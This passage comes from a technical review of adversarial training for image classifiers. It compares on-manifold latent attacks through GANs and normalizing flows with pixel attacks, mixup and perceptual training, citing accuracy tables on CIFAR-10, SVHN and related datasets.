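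The obvious explanation is that the GAN cannot reproduce a photograph exactly, so the network trains on altered versions of visibly different pictures and then has to classify real ones. Xiao and colleagues provide some support for this. They also trained on CIFAR-10 with a pixel attack and a latent attack through an inexact generator, but added the latent examples to ordinary PGD examples. Their network scored 49.8% under PGD, almost the same as the 50.2% from pixel training alone, and its accuracy under the latent attack rose from 8.5% to 28.5%. An imperfect generator seems to do much less harm when the training set also includes attacks on the real photographs.

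So the test shows that exact reconstruction matters when the network trains only on generated images, but it provides little evidence about whether the flow has captured the manifold. It lacks a control that replaces the flow with the identity map, which reconstructs perfectly without learning anything. With the stated budgets, the joint attack would then be an ordinary pixel attack of about 8.5 levels instead of 8. Training a network against that attack would show how much of the flow's advantage comes from its learned geometry.

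Lau and colleagues checked whether a larger pixel budget could explain the result. Doubling it to 16/255 gives almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack as the joint attack does, and higher accuracy under JPEG and $L_2$, but clean accuracy drops to 68.9%. This is good evidence that larger pixel changes cannot replace the latent changes without a greater loss of clean accuracy. The comparison with the 8/255 baseline is less clear, because one table lists that network as trained with five PGD steps and another lists the same accuracies for ten.

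### Exactness and unseen attacks

DMAT, with its inexact GAN, has the best average under the unseen attacks, at 41.2% compared with 37.6% for the full method. Lau and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the inexact reconstruction. A network trained on pictures that lack fine detail may learn to rely on it less, which could help against JPEG and $L_2$ attacks because they mostly change fine detail.

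They also ran DMAT with exact codes from the flow, which tests this explanation fairly directly.

| DMAT on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack | Elastic | JPEG | $L_2$ | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a GAN | 82.8 | 34.1 | 56.7 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
| With a flow | 86.5 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 35.1 |

The flow raises clean accuracy and adds 9 points under AutoAttack but loses 12 points under JPEG and 10 under $L_2$, which fits the explanation. The joint attack with a GAN only partly fits, since it did better than its flow counterpart under $L_2$ but 10 points worse under JPEG. The GAN's advantage disappears on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the averages over unseen attacks are 16.5% for GAN-based DMAT, 18.1% for AT and 21.9% for the full method. Inexact reconstruction may help on one dataset by acting as a kind of blur without being a dependable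 defence.

On CIFAR-10, mixup without any generator averages 37.7% accuracy under the unseen attacks, level with the full method, and has higher clean accuracy. Its accuracy is six points lower under AutoAttack, so the full method still offers a better balance. Robust mixup adds only about half a point to most columns when combined with the joint attack.

Lau and colleagues rank the methods by an average that also includes clean accuracy and the attacks they count as seen. The full method comes first with 49.25%, ahead of TRADES with 49.13%. However, their tables list the accuracy of TRADES under $L_2$ as 22.72% in one place and 23.72% in another, and the higher figure would put TRADES first. Adding the joint attack to TRADES helps less than adding it to AT. Accuracy under Elastic rises by 3.9 points instead of 14.5, and accuracy under JPEG does not change.

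The method's largest margin is on OM-ImageNet, where it averages 48.1% under the six unseen attacks, compared with 42.7% for DMAT. It also scores 50.9% under pixel PGD, 13 points above DMAT, though its clean accuracy is four points lower. But the StyleGAN that made these images already provides their exact codes, and Lau and colleagues say they did not need a flow to compute them. The result is therefore evidence for combining both changes in one image, perhaps with help from robust mixup, but not for invertibility.

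### Latent changes alone

Yüksel and colleagues instead used Glow to raise clean accuracy. They encode a training image, change its code using either random noise or PGD in latent space, decode it, and train on the result. On CIFAR-10 they run PGD for three steps. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent after training on 5% or all of the CIFAR-10 training images. Cutout, one of the comparison methods, hides a random square of each image.

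| Training | 5% of the images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attack, VAE-GAN | 58.9 | 94.2 |
| Ordinary, with flips and crops | 64.1 | 95.2 |
| Cutout | 66.8 | 96.0 |
| Random latent noise, flow | 70.1 | 96.3 |
| Mixup | 73.4 | 95.9 |
| Latent attack, flow | 80.4 | 96.6 |

The VAE-GAN row uses the method of Stutz and colleagues, which lowers accuracy on these real photographs. The flow raises accuracy, and Yüksel and colleagues attribute the gain to exact encoding and decoding. Lau and colleagues later reached 96.9% by training without pixel changes and adding robust mixup.

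The two generators differ in more than exact coding. The VAE-GAN compresses each picture to 25 numbers, while the flow keeps all 3,072. The flow was also trained on flipped and cropped pictures, and the VAE-GAN was not. When Yüksel and colleagues removed this augmentation from both in the 5% setting, accuracy was 49.8% with ordinary training, 49.4% with the VAE-GAN and 58.2% with the flow. The flow still gave the highest accuracy, but its gain over ordinary training fell from 16 points to 8. They list separating the effect of exact coding from that of generator quality as future work.

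Yüksel and colleagues trained classifiers on 5% of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and perturbed the images with a flow trained on either SVHN or CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. Accuracy was 81.2% with ordinary training, 86.9% with latent attacks through the SVHN flow, and 90.5% with latent attacks through the CIFAR-10 flow. If the benefit depended on following the right manifold, the SVHN flow should have helped more. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 flow may transfer because flows encode images exactly, so a neighbourhood of a code maps to a neighbourhood of the image even for images unlike the training data.

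These latent changes are also large. On CIFAR-10 they move the image by an average $L_2$ distance of 4.6, and the largest change to a single pixel value averages 0.44, or 112 levels out of 255. As a group, the altered images still resemble the training data much more than PGD images do, scoring 3.65 against 23.61 on a standard statistical measure where lower is closer. That measure compares whole collections of images, so it cannot confirm that each image keeps its label. The training uses one flow for all classes. The better test accuracy suggests that few labels change, but nobody checked this with human viewers.

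Pixel training makes a network more vulnerable to this attack. Accuracy under it is 58.8% after ordinary training, 36.2% after pixel PGD training and 76.4% after latent training. Conversely, Lau and colleagues report that training on latent changes from the flow does not make a network robust to pixel attacks, even though a latent box has as many dimensions as the image. In the two-dimensional example, too, training barely reduced the classifier's off-manifold weight when off-manifold changes were heavily penalized. The joint threat model therefore needs its pixel part, which the lemma leaves out.

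### Comparisons with perceptual training

Lau and colleagues compare their method with perceptual adversarial training (PAT) only on CIFAR-10-C, a set of randomly distorted CIFAR-10 test images. For this test they cut the pixel budget to 1/255.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% |
| Fast PAT | 82.4% |
| $L_\infty$ AT | 82.7% |
| $L_2$ AT | 83.4% |
| RLAT | 84.1% |
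| Full joint method | 84.6% |

The joint method is half a point ahead of RLAT, and the paper gives no error bars. The result also doesn't transfer to attacks, because these distortions are random and the networks use much smaller training budgets than PAT does for adversarial robustness.

The paper does not compare its method with PAT on unseen adversarial attacks, the setting PAT was designed for, and no later study appears to have done so. Results from separate papers cannot replace that comparison because the tests differ. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their networks on warps and colour shifts, whereas Lau and colleagues used Elastic and JPEG. Both used $L_2$, but possibly with different budgets. Laidlaw and colleagues do compare PAT with manifold regularisation, but despite its name, that method uses neither a generator nor on-manifold examples.

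In the closest thing to a direct comparison, an experiment by Poursaeed and colleagues, training with a StyleGAN did slightly better than PAT. But that generator's noise inputs allow fine pixel changes, so the result does little to settle which threat model transfers better.

A fair trial would need to choose its attacks with care because, as Liang and colleagues warn, an "unseen" attack may still produce a familiar kind of perturbation. They found that perceptual and $L_2$ attacks produce perturbations with similar sparsity patterns. An $L_1$ attack reduced both PAT and $L_2$-trained networks to 0% accuracy on ImageNet-100. They conclude that the benefit of perceptual distances for generalisation is unclear. That conclusion applies to the three tests on CIFAR-10, though it is too strong for warps and colour shifts, where PAT has a real advantage. Of the three CIFAR-10 attacks, JPEG and $L_2$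 are both close to pixel noise, so only Elastic is clearly different, and mixup alone does about as well against Elastic as the joint method.

### Flows and joint training since then

Flows have other uses in attack and defence. *AdvFlow* (2020) used a flow trained on clean data to attack classifiers without access to their gradients, and its images were harder for detectors to spot than those of an earlier attack. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) generates attacks with invertible networks because these neither add nor lose information. *FlowPure* (2025) is a defence that uses continuous flows to purify attacked images. Recent latent attacks such as *Latent Transfer Attack* often use pretrained generators without exact inverses instead.

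Combining on-manifold and off-manifold examples has spread beyond photographs. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) uses both to train networks that recognise actions from the positions of a person's joints. In two of three networks, on-manifold examples mainly improved accuracy and off-manifold ones mainly improved robustness. In the third, on-manifold examples improved both, and adding off-manifold ones could make the results worse.

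For detectors of AI-generated images, exact manifold information about one class takes almost no extra work to get, because a known generator makes the fake images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) perturbs a diffusion model's starting noise, runs the full generation process, and trains a detector on the results. This raised average accuracy from 79.2% to 94.6%, a much larger gain than pixel attacks gave. The method did not need a flow, though the test measures how well the detector generalises, not how well it resists an attacker.

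Lau and colleagues regard the extra generator as a drawback and suggest dropping it. A classifier built from invertible layers could use its own features as the latent space. By their lemma, latent attacks on this classifier would be self-bounded perceptual attacks with exact projection, which RLAT approximates. This design would remove the relaxation without a separate model of the data, but we could no longer claim to know the manifold.
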